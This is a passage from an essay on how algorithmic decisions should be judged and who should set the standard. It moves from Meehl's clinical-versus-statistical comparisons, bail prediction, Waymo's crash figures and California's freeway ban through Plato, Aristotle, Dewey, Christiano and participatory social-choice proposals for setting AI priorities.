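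If a later biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, developers should use the biopsy result as the label. The algorithm is then judged on accuracy rather than agreement with practitioners. For decisions that no later evidence can settle, developers can ask a panel of experts. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if all three make the same mistakes, for example because they learned them from the same textbook.

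Practitioners can trust machines too much, so their willingness to delegate a decision is an imperfect test, even if it is a better one than labels because it reflects a judgment of the machine as a whole. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 experiment, published in *PLOS Digital Health*, in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease. They tended to go along with an AI's classification of patients even when the results contradicted it. In the Moment reduces this danger by hiding which decisions come from a machine, but if the machine and the practitioner share a mistake, the practitioner will still think the decision-maker is right.

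### If the machine is better than its judges

Suppose a nurse sends 80 of 100 patients to the right place, either a bed or the waiting room. A program that copies the nurse's decisions gets an agreement score of 100%, although it is right about only 80 patients. A program that is right about all 100 scores only 80%, because it disagrees with the nurse about the 20 patients the nurse got wrong. Agreement can therefore show that a program is as good as the practitioners it is compared with, but not that it is better, because every improvement on their decisions counts as an error.

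One reply is that people can recognise a better decision than the one they would have made. Blind comparison relies on this, and a model in GDPval can beat the professional outright. In HealthBench, physicians who could see responses from models of September 2024 wrote better ones. When they started from the responses of April 2025 models, their edits no longer raised the score on physicians' own criteria.

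That reply holds only if graders can see why the better answer is better. If a model recommends a treatment that every physician wrongly believes is useless, it will lose points under the physicians' criteria and lose the blind comparison.

Another reply is that a program can't surpass a practitioner on questions of pure priority. If a medic understands the consequences and would rather treat three moderate casualties than one critical one, a program can't be more accurate about that preference than the medic is. But few decisions are questions of pure priority, and a program may be worth using for its accuracy even if its priorities differ slightly from the medic's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* makes this argument formally. A person needs an agent to share their values almost perfectly before trusting it with any problem, but may not need this for one kind of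 problem if the agent knows more than they do or has better options available.

Suppose 10 of 100 emergency patients will deteriorate. A nurse who considers a missed patient 19 times as bad as an unnecessary bed misses four of them and gives out 20 unnecessary beds. A program whose designers set that ratio at 10 misses one patient and gives out 10 unnecessary beds. Weighted by the nurse's ratio, the nurse's errors total 4 × 19 + 20 = 96 and the program's total 1 × 19 + 10 = 29. The nurse should delegate to the program even though its designers weigh the errors differently, but could not learn this from an agreement score. The comparison requires finding out which patients deteriorated, which is also how researchers discovered that simple statistical rules can outperform clinicians.

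## Average results against human decision-makers

Under a fifth standard, an algorithm decides well if its decisions turn out better on average than those of the people who would otherwise decide. To apply this standard to its triage program, a hospital needs a record of what happened to the patients and a way to score the results. It doesn't need to know the best possible way of sorting patients, and its nurses don't have to agree with the program or with one another.

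The standard is attractive because somebody has to sort the patients either way. Suppose a program would miss four deteriorating patients a month and the nurses miss six, while both give beds to the same number of patients who don't need them. A hospital that rejects the program because it makes mistakes will miss two more patients a month than it would have with the program.

### Meehl's question

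The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether experts or formulas make more accurate predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht sets out Meehl's conditions. The question must have only a few possible answers. The expert and the formula must work from the same information, which can include an interviewer's impressions if somebody records them in a form the formula can use. The formula combines the information by fixed steps, based on how similar cases turned out in the past, while the expert combines it in their head. Both are judged by their average accuracy.

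The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 factors in their favour, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

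| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The score only matched the better psychiatrist in each column, but the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score had to classify everyone. Burgess hoped the score would make parole fairer and less political.

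Later reviews of many such comparisons found that formulas were often no more accurate than experts, but were rarely less accurate. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons. The formula was more accurate by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%. When the formula was more accurate, the margin was often wide. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

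### Why the formula rarely loses

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A formula must make the same prediction about all 100.

If the prediction is a probability, p, and the measure is squared error, the average error is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = p² − 0.6p + 0.3.

If 30% of a group has the outcome, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the group's own rate, 0.3, which has an error of 0.21. A forecast of 0.5 has an average error of 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has an average error of 0.30.

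Suppose about 30 of 100 men will reoffend, and nothing is known that distinguishes them from the other 70. If each prediction must be yes or no and the score is the share of correct predictions, the best answer is "no" for everyone, which is right about 70 times in 100. A psychiatrist who knew the reoffending rate and picked 30 men at random would be right about 9 of the 30 who reoffend and 49 of the 70 who don't, or 58 men in total. The psychiatrist's predictions would reflect the group's reoffending rate more realistically but score lower. If a missed reoffender counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, the best answer would be "yes" for everyone.

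The same reasoning works for any group and any measure, because the best prediction is the one that scores best under the scoring rule, given the group's rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree on the measure, the best procedure is a statistical rule, which an expert with the same data can match but not beat.

However, the proof concerns the best formula in hindsight. A real formula has to estimate the group's rate from past cases, and that estimate can be poor, as it was for the traveller with records of only ten flights, or go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. The proof shows that no expert can beat the best formula, but a particular hospital may not have that formula. The meta-analyses are still needed to show that the formulas people build are usually good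 enough.

Recht developed these ideas in a book, *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026. Henry Farrell reviewed it in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, on the blog Programmable Mutter. Farrell explains that researchers can easily score people against machines only on tasks with clear goals and good data, which are also the tasks that machines do well. We therefore learn little about decisions that are hard to score when a machine beats people on such tests. In Recht's view, optimisation cannot settle a trade-off between goals when people disagree about how much each goal matters.

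Kun (2026), another reviewer, largely agrees but thinks the book has little to do with computers, since people could have made most of the bad decisions it describes with pencil and paper. Burgess's score, for example, needs no computer. Kun also objects to any suggestion that a clear measure is enough for a machine to find the best solution. He works on compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a machine. The speed and memory use of compiled code are easy to measure, but compilers still rely mostly on rules of thumb because a full search for the best result would take too long.

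### The broken leg

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group rates to individuals at all. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the chance depends on the pattern of that person's own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind by saying that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

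Hill's answer works against the general objection, but an expert may still notice something about a case that the formula leaves out. Meehl's own example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of his going near zero, while a formula with no entry for broken legs will still give 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such exceptions, but he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," because researchers can count how often clinicians are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose a formula answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a clinician overrules it on 100 of them. Since each question has only two possible answers, the clinician is right only when the formula is wrong. If the clinician is right on 60 of the 100, the number of correct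 answers rises to 820. If the clinician is right on only 30, it falls to 760, however sure the clinician felt.

A 1989 review by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that clinicians failed to beat a formula even when they had extra information, such as an interview. Meehl still considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and they may also be needed to make the observations that a formula uses.

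In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah developed a way to find cases where an expert can improve on an algorithm. They group cases that a set of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart, then test whether an expert can. In one test, three radiologists and eight leading algorithms examined 500 chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But every algorithm answered "yes" on 148 of the X-rays. Among the patients in that group who did not have a collapsed lung, the radiologists correctly answered "no" for 19% to 48%.

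Whether the radiologists did better on these 148 patients depends on the measure. The published rates imply that 106 of the patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times, so none was much more accurate than the algorithms. Alur and colleagues instead used a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, and by that measure all three radiologists beat all eight algorithms. The answers treated as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so any mistakes that radiologists tend to share would have counted in the three radiologists' favour. But the three saw only the X-rays, and a doctor who had examined the patients might have done better.

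Their second test used photographs of teams who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. An algorithm predicted with 72% accuracy whether each team had succeeded, compared with 67% for the best group of people. But among teams that the algorithm rated about equally likely to have succeeded, people's guesses still helped predict which ones had. If we only compare the accuracy of people and algorithms, we can therefore miss the better option of using people's judgement where it adds information.

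### Prediction and treatment

Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better treatment. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that psychologists have compared how well doctors and formulas assess risk, but not how well they choose treatments, a choice that also depends on the patient's preferences. In addition, most of the studies tested yes-or-no predictions, which do not show how high the doctor thinks the risk is. A doctor who predicts that a patient will not fall ill may think the risk is 2% or 45%.

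One American guideline recommends routine monitoring for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is below 1.7%, and something more aggressive, such as more frequent mammograms, for women above that level. Suppose a doctor puts a woman's risk at 10% when it is really 3%. The estimate is badly wrong, but it leads to the same treatment as the true figure would. If another doctor puts a 1.6% risk at 1.8%, the estimate is very close but leads to the wrong treatment under the guideline. Measured by squared error, the first doctor's estimate is more than a thousand times worse. A woman who finds extra scans very distressing might also reasonably want a higher cut-off than 1.7%, whatever her risk.

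The tool that many doctors use to calculate a woman's risk of breast cancer uses eight pieces of information, including her age and how many of her close relatives have had the disease. It doesn't include more distant relatives or heavy drinking. A doctor can consider these too, but the extra information only helps if the doctor uses it well. Suppose a guideline recommends routine monitoring for 100 women, and 10 of them would be better off with aggressive treatment, by 5 points each on some scale of wellbeing. A doctor who finds all 10 gains 50 points for them. But if the doctor also gives aggressive treatment to 20 of the other women, who lose 3 points each, the total loss is 60 points, so following the guideline would have been better.

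Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the psychological research is not enough to show that doctors should have to follow guidelines. This seems right, and it is consistent with Meehl's finding about prediction. A hospital could accept both conclusions by having a formula estimate the risk and leaving the choice of treatment to the doctor and patient.

### When nobody sees the outcome

To compare average results, researchers have to know what happened in each case, but sometimes the decision itself prevents this. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

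Comparing a program with judges can make the program look better than it is, because the data show only whether released defendants returned to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge jails 40 who behave threateningly in the courtroom and releases the other 60, of whom 6 fail to return. A program trained on the records, which don't include courtroom behavior, will estimate that defendants like these fail to return 10% of the time, and may recommend releasing all 100. But if half of the 40 would also have failed to return, the true rate is 26%.

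The best-known attempt to deal with this is a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). It compares judges who see similar defendants but differ in how lenient they are. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 fail to return, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 fail to return. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have a program choose 10 more to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who failed to return, the program ends up with 80 releases and 12 failures, two fewer than the strict judge. The researchers never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

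Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to return to court by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 42% without more failures. These were simulations, and they did not cover everything a judge might care about, such as whether a defendant would lose a job. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan re-examined New York's judges using a method that allows for information and priorities that judges have but the records do not show. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This supports the claim that an algorithm could improve on some judges, but it is a more cautious result than the earlier estimates.

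Emergency departments have a similar problem. If a nurse gives a patient a bed and the patient does well because of prompt treatment, the record shows only the good outcome. A program trained on such records might predict that similar patients can safely wait. Alur and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to predictions that do not affect the outcome, such as a radiologist's opinion on whether a lung has collapsed.

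### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are easier to compare with people in this respect, because injuries usually become known whoever was driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, including those where another party was at fault. Waymo estimates that the rate for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower. Its rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death is 95% lower.

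Part of the 82% comes from a correction for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, its rate would still be about 74% lower. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

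The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the company's own figure. They also had 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them. The reduction in such crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more of them than human drivers, though the sample there was small. The calculation relies on 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported. Still, two quite different methods show that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do.

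On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents and gradually brought them back from late July. After the ban, it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

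The ban is consistent with the injury figures. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they do not affect the injury rate. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers also excludes freeways. A low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence of how safely a car handles a closed freeway lane.

A regulator also has reasons not to wait for average results. When a human driver enters a construction site by mistake, the problem is usually limited to that driver, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one may be in all of them. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company issued two recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for driving in closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that Waymo was still working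 on a fix. Faults that persist after a correction are also a reason for concern, even before they injure anyone, and federal investigators were examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's average is hard to interpret because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 271 million miles may reflect a program that no longer exists. Remote staff also help cars in difficulty, so the figures measure people and software together. Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging safety, but he expects that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

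California requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. This is closer to a minimum standard than to a comparison with human drivers. Someone who judges only by average results could object that passengers who cannot take a driverless car on the freeway will often travel with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than people there too, the ban will cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it cannot show whether its cars are safer than people on freeways.

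## Who should set the standard

California and Waymo judged the same cars by different standards, and more data about the cars would not settle which standard is better, so it matters who chooses. The usual candidates are the technical specialists who build a system, the domain generalists who know the field it works in, and the people it affects or their representatives.

### What the builders know

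Specialists' main argument for setting the standard is that it must be testable to protect anyone, and they know what the data can measure and what a program can achieve. A hospital manager who asks only for a "safe and fair" triage program, for example, has not given engineers a requirement they can test.

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), after fifteen years of applying machine learning in government, argue for comparing a model with whatever the organisation does now. Without an explicit baseline, critics can keep asking for something better, and the model never goes into use. In one of their examples, the builders of a program meant to keep people out of jail before trial compared it with the rule that court services already used to set priorities. De Unánue and Sobrino add that many organisations resist describing their current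 practice because doing so is often embarrassing. A manager may therefore have private reasons to prefer a vague standard.

Specialists can also spot when reasonable-sounding demands contradict each other. Suppose a hospital committee wants the triage program to treat older and younger patients alike in three ways. In each group, the program should find 80% of the patients who will deteriorate, and half of the patients it sends to a bed should need one. It should also give unnecessary beds to the same share of stable patients in both groups. The program can't meet all three demands, because older patients deteriorate more often.

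| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who will deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
| Deteriorating patients given a bed (80%) | 160 | 40 |
| Stable patients given a bed (the same number again) | 160 | 40 |
| Share of all stable patients given a bed | 20% | 4% |

A program that meets the first two demands cannot meet the third. De Unánue and Sobrino cite proofs by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that certain measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. A committee without a specialist could easily write a standard that no program can meet.

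But knowing that the demands conflict doesn't give engineers any special insight into which to drop. De Unánue and Sobrino think the choice is political and belongs to stakeholders, not technicians. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, warn that developers choosing a model's architecture can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion altogether. Developers who set the standard for their own program may also be tempted to measure whatever it does well.

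### The flute-player and the flute-maker

The classic argument for letting users instruct makers comes from Plato's *Republic*. Plato distinguishes the skills of using an object, making it and depicting it. He argues that an object is good to the extent that it serves its use, so the person with the most experience of using it knows most about whether it is good. A flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker follows the player's instructions. The maker gets correct beliefs about flutes from the player, who has knowledge, while a painter of flutes has neither knowledge nor correct beliefs. Plato uses this argument to criticize poets, who he thinks describe generals and cobblers without understanding either trade.

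In an emergency department, the triage nurse who uses a program is a better judge of it than the engineer who built it. The engineer may be pleased with its risk estimates, while the nurse notices that it rates every crying toddler as an emergency because crying raises the pulse. The nurse also knows what the estimates are for, and that even an accurate warning is useless if it comes after the patient already looks ill.

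Users don't always know more than makers, though. Plato's translator quotes the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge's remark that people who do things for others generally know more about those things than the people they serve, as a groom knows more about horses than his master. *How to play the Platonic flute* argues that the three roles don't pick out three kinds of people, since anyone could be a user, a maker or an imitator, and that it is unclear what the flute-player's knowledge consists of.

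Plato's other example shows a bigger problem. He says a horseman knows what makes a good bit, while the smith who forges it does not. But a bit that gives the rider excellent control may still hurt the horse, and the rider may not care. The user of a triage program is the nurse or the department's manager, and the patients' position is closer to the horse's. A manager might be very pleased with a program that keeps the corridor clear by leaving borderline patients in the waiting room. Plato's argument is a good reason to prefer domain generalists to specialists, but it gives no authority to the people they use the tool on.

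Plato did not extend the argument to politics either. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) lists Plato's ideal city among the best-known proposals for giving experts more power than other citizens.

### The occupant, the guest and the wearer of the shoe

In *Politics*, Aristotle discusses the objection that only a doctor can judge whether another doctor has treated a patient well. By the same reasoning, only people who know geometry can choose a geometer, and ordinary citizens should not elect officials or hold them to account.

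One of Aristotle's replies is that a group can judge better than its best member, because different people notice different things. He compares this to a feast to which many people contribute. His other reply is that makers are not always the best judges of what they make. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. The pilot is a skilled user, like Plato's flute-player, but the occupant and the guest need no skill to judge well, because they live in the house and eat the food.

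Aristotle also allows for a judge who has studied a field but doesn't practise it. Besides ordinary and leading doctors, he mentions the intelligent person who has studied medicine, and he trusts that person's judgement as much as a professional's. This is a better argument for domain generalists than Plato's, because it doesn't require them to be the tool's users.

He thinks the argument from numbers fails for some groups of people, since otherwise it would work for animals too. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet makes this limit more precise. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Large numbers help only when each person judges better than a coin toss and they do not all make the same mistake.

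Aristotle would let ordinary citizens elect officials and hold them to account, but not hold high office individually. He also argues, on practical grounds, that a state that excludes many poor people from office will be full of enemies. Patients who have no say in how a hospital sorts them may likewise distrust a program even if it sorts them well.

The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann. Dewey argued that the wearer knows best whether a shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He thought that technical expertise works well once somebody has settled on good goals, but that experts who become a separate class lose touch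 with the needs they are supposed to serve. In his view, ordinary people don't have to carry out the experts' investigations. They only have to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns, which they could do far better if they had the facts. He valued voting largely for the discussion that comes before it, which brings to light troubles that officials would otherwise miss.

For the triage program, patients can report things that neither the engineer nor the nurse would think to measure. For example, a parent may find a four-hour wait bearable only if they get some news during it.

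The occupant, the guest and the wearer of the shoe can feel some faults but not others. Someone who lives in a house knows that the stairs are steep but may not know that the ceiling contains asbestos. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, gives a political example. For a long time, people did not think that free-wheeling talk about sex in an office could intimidate and silence women, and the women themselves may not have clearly understood that it did. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and learn about its effects.

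Algorithms can easily harm people without their knowing it, because each person sees only their own case. Suppose a triage program misses 4% of the deteriorating patients from one part of a city and 2% of those from another. A patient who waited too long can't tell from one visit whether the program is biased or they were unlucky. Only someone with the records of thousands of patients could find the difference. The people affected still have a claim to decide how much the difference matters, but they need specialists to discover it.

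### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, has tried to turn this mutual dependence into a division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims society should pursue and legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) illustrates the reason for this division with his admission that voters do not know enough to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist one. Choosing well would require a good deal of economics, but voters can still decide what they want trade policy to achieve.

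Christiano looks for a role for citizens that puts them in charge but doesn't take so much time that it interferes with their work and families. He argues that citizens are in charge if everyone else faithfully pursues the aims they chose. The aims have to be fairly definite, and where they conflict, citizens have to say how much of one they would give up for another.

He thinks citizens should choose the aims because people disagree deeply about values, and no publicly accepted test identifies who understands them best. He does not claim that everyone is equally wise. Anyone may decide that a priest or a professor has better moral judgement and follow their advice. But if the state gave some people more power because it considered them wiser, it would appear to treat their interests as more important. Even a majority's decisions lose their authority if they violate equal basic rights. If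 equal treatment in an emergency is such a right, a majority of younger patients could not legitimately adopt a rule that sends everyone over 70 to the back of the queue.

The arrangement works only if experts pursue the aims they were given and not their own. Prijić-Samaržija describes four mechanisms that Christiano relies on, and each has a rough equivalent in a hospital:

- **Solidarity.** Some experts share the outlook of the people they work for, such as a statistician employed by a patients' association.
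- **Overlapping understanding.** People with some of the relevant knowledge can follow part of the reasoning, as an emergency doctor who knows some statistics could.
- **Competition.** Experts with different loyalties look for mistakes in one another's work, as a rival supplier would.
- **Sanctions.** Experts who fail lose their reputation or their position, or in this case the contract.

Prijić-Samaržija objected that Christiano's original account required blind trust, because the mechanisms only had to work and citizens didn't need to know whether they did. She wanted citizens to have evidence that the experts deserved their trust. Christiano agreed that this was a fault, and now holds that citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are pursuing citizens' aims. He thinks the same mechanisms can provide it. A citizen who can't follow an economic model can still notice when other economists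 say that a party's model is badly wrong. This seems plausible for national politics, where parties, newspapers and universities all have reasons to point out such errors, but less plausible for a program that one company sells to one hospital, because there may be no rival experts looking at it.

A harder objection is that people often revise their aims when they learn about the means. Suppose a panel of patients decides that nobody with more than a 2% risk of deteriorating should wait. The engineers then calculate that 450 of every 1,000 patients would need a bed immediately, and the department can manage only 250. The panel reconsiders and accepts 5%, so it is still setting the aim after the engineers have begun their work.

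Christiano could answer that the panel should have said from the start how far it would relax the limit if beds were short. But the panel would have needed a different answer for every number of beds, and for every other drawback that might turn up, such as longer waits for people with broken wrists. That would be a lot of work, and he had promised not to demand too much of citizens. In practice, citizens and experts have to talk more than once. Whether the experts' choice of means already contains choices about values is a related question that needs its own evidence.

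### Choosing from a menu

De Unánue and Sobrino propose a division of labour that allows for such revisions. The data scientist sets out the possible models and the consequences of each, and the stakeholder chooses. A menu for the triage program might look like this, with figures for every 1,000 patients:

| Highest risk allowed to wait | Patients given a bed | Deteriorating patients left waiting |
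|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 2 |
| 5% | 250 | 8 |
| 9% | 150 | 15 |

The panel can now choose between the options without saying in the abstract how bad a missed patient is. Moving from 9% to 5% takes 100 more beds and catches seven more patients, or about 13 unnecessary beds for each additional patient caught. Moving from 5% to 2% adds about 32 unnecessary beds for each. If the panel chooses 5%, it implicitly judges a missed patient to be as bad as somewhere between 13 and 32 unnecessary beds.

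De Unánue and Sobrino also want stakeholders to keep revisiting the choice, because a model changes the situation it was built for. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to rank cases, it gives the high-scoring ones more attention and interviews more of their witnesses. The records then differ from those the model was trained on, and the original aim may no longer make sense a year later.

Whoever writes the menu has a lot of influence over the choice. The table above, for example, has no column for waiting times and no row for hiring another nurse. The wording of the results matters too. The 9% limit leaves almost twice as many deteriorating patients waiting as the 5% limit does. An engineer could just as truthfully report that 98.5% of patients avoid a dangerous wait under the first limit and 99.2% under the second, which makes the choice look trivial. Christiano agrees that framing can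 threaten democratic decisions, especially when people rely on shortcuts, but he hopes that open argument between opponents will make manipulation harder. For a menu, that would mean letting a second specialist, who answers to the panel, add rows and columns.

It also matters who the stakeholder is. De Unánue and Sobrino call a model good if it produces the effects its institution intends, and their stakeholder generally seems to be that institution. In the prosecutor's office, this would be the chief prosecutor, not the victims or defendants. Their proposal takes the choice of standard away from specialists but may give it to domain generalists.

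### A vote at every stage

Bachmann and colleagues would give everyone a system affects, often including the general public, a say throughout its development. They call these people "stakeholders". The decisions they list are whether to build the system at all, what data, labels, architecture and training objectives to use, what values should guide its behaviour, and whether to release it. They say a small number of people currently make most of these choices.

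They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and match each stage to a kind of voting problem that researchers have already studied. Picking a few measures of success from a long list is like electing a committee, and some election methods ensure that minorities get a share of the seats. To choose an architecture, engineers could shortlist the designs powerful enough for the job and let the public vote on those, or the public could vote mainly to veto designs it finds unacceptable.

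One proposal for setting numerical limits is to take the median of people's answers. Suppose five people say how many unnecessary beds are as bad as one missed patient, and their answers are 10, 15, 19, 30 and 50. The median is 19, which gives the 5% limit, and the average is about 25. If the person who answered 50 says 500 instead, the median stays at 19, but the average jumps to about 115 and a limit based on it falls below 1%. Averaging therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate.

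Social choice theory also offers tests of whether a system takes people's wishes into account. One test is that nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. Another is that if everyone prefers one available result to a second, the system should not choose the second. Bachmann and colleagues point out that equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally. An AI system will rarely pass such tests every time, so they suggest counting how often it fails. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students find university courses. If it repeatedly leaves out a university with suitable courses, the university has grounds for complaint even if no single answer was unreasonable.

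Bachmann and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework. They say nobody has worked out how to choose the measures and the limits in a single fair vote, or how to find out what non-experts want from highly technical decisions. They also leave open who counts as a stakeholder and whose votes should weigh more. They think people should settle those two questions democratically, perhaps through a council that experts advise. But someone has to choose the council, and someone has to decide how many patients, nurses and taxpayers get a vote before a voting rule can combine their wishes.

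### A trial at a food charity

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a small trial of a similar approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that feed people. Someone had to decide where to send each donation. Choosing a nearby organisation saved the driver time, but one further away might serve a poorer neighbourhood.

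The researchers recruited donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's own staff. Each participant built a model of their own priorities. They compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food, and a learning algorithm inferred a scoring rule from their choices. Participants could also write a rule themselves, then choose whichever of the two represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method. The participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should have.

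Under the Borda count, a recipient gets points for its place in each ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0 when there are three recipients. Suppose three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although three of the five models put A first. This breaks the majority criterion, one of the rules that Bachmann and colleagues discuss, which requires an option to win if more than half of the voters rank it first. Some people would call that a flaw, while others would say that B is the better compromise because no model ranks it last. Mathematics can show which rules each voting method breaks, but people still have to decide which of those failures they can accept.

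Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. When the researchers ran the combined algorithm on past donations, it assigned more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions. This is good evidence that people with no technical training can help set an algorithm's priorities in detail. However, the decisions were unusually easy to describe, and the participants were few and willing. The people who eat the food also did not have a group of their own among the four.

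Critics of participation worry that organisations will ask people for their views and then do what they had already planned. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a version of this criticism about data. Millions of people help train AI systems by solving puzzles that websites use to detect bots, or by writing online reviews, and some researchers call them "co-designers". These contributors often don't see what they do as valuable, or even as work. They usually receive no payment or credit and have no influence over what the systems are for.

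The participants in the Pittsburgh trial had real influence, since their models determined the rankings. But they were deciding how the algorithm should choose recipients, not whether the charity should use one, which is the first decision on Bachmann and colleagues' list. A simple check for token participation is to run a system with and without the participants' input and compare the results. If nothing changes, either the participants wanted what the organisation already planned to do or their views did not count.

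### Mathematicians against a benchmark

Mathematicians have openly challenged a standard that AI companies chose. The companies had been using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark, counting an AI system as successful if it solved one. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that the race to solve famous problems harms mathematics.

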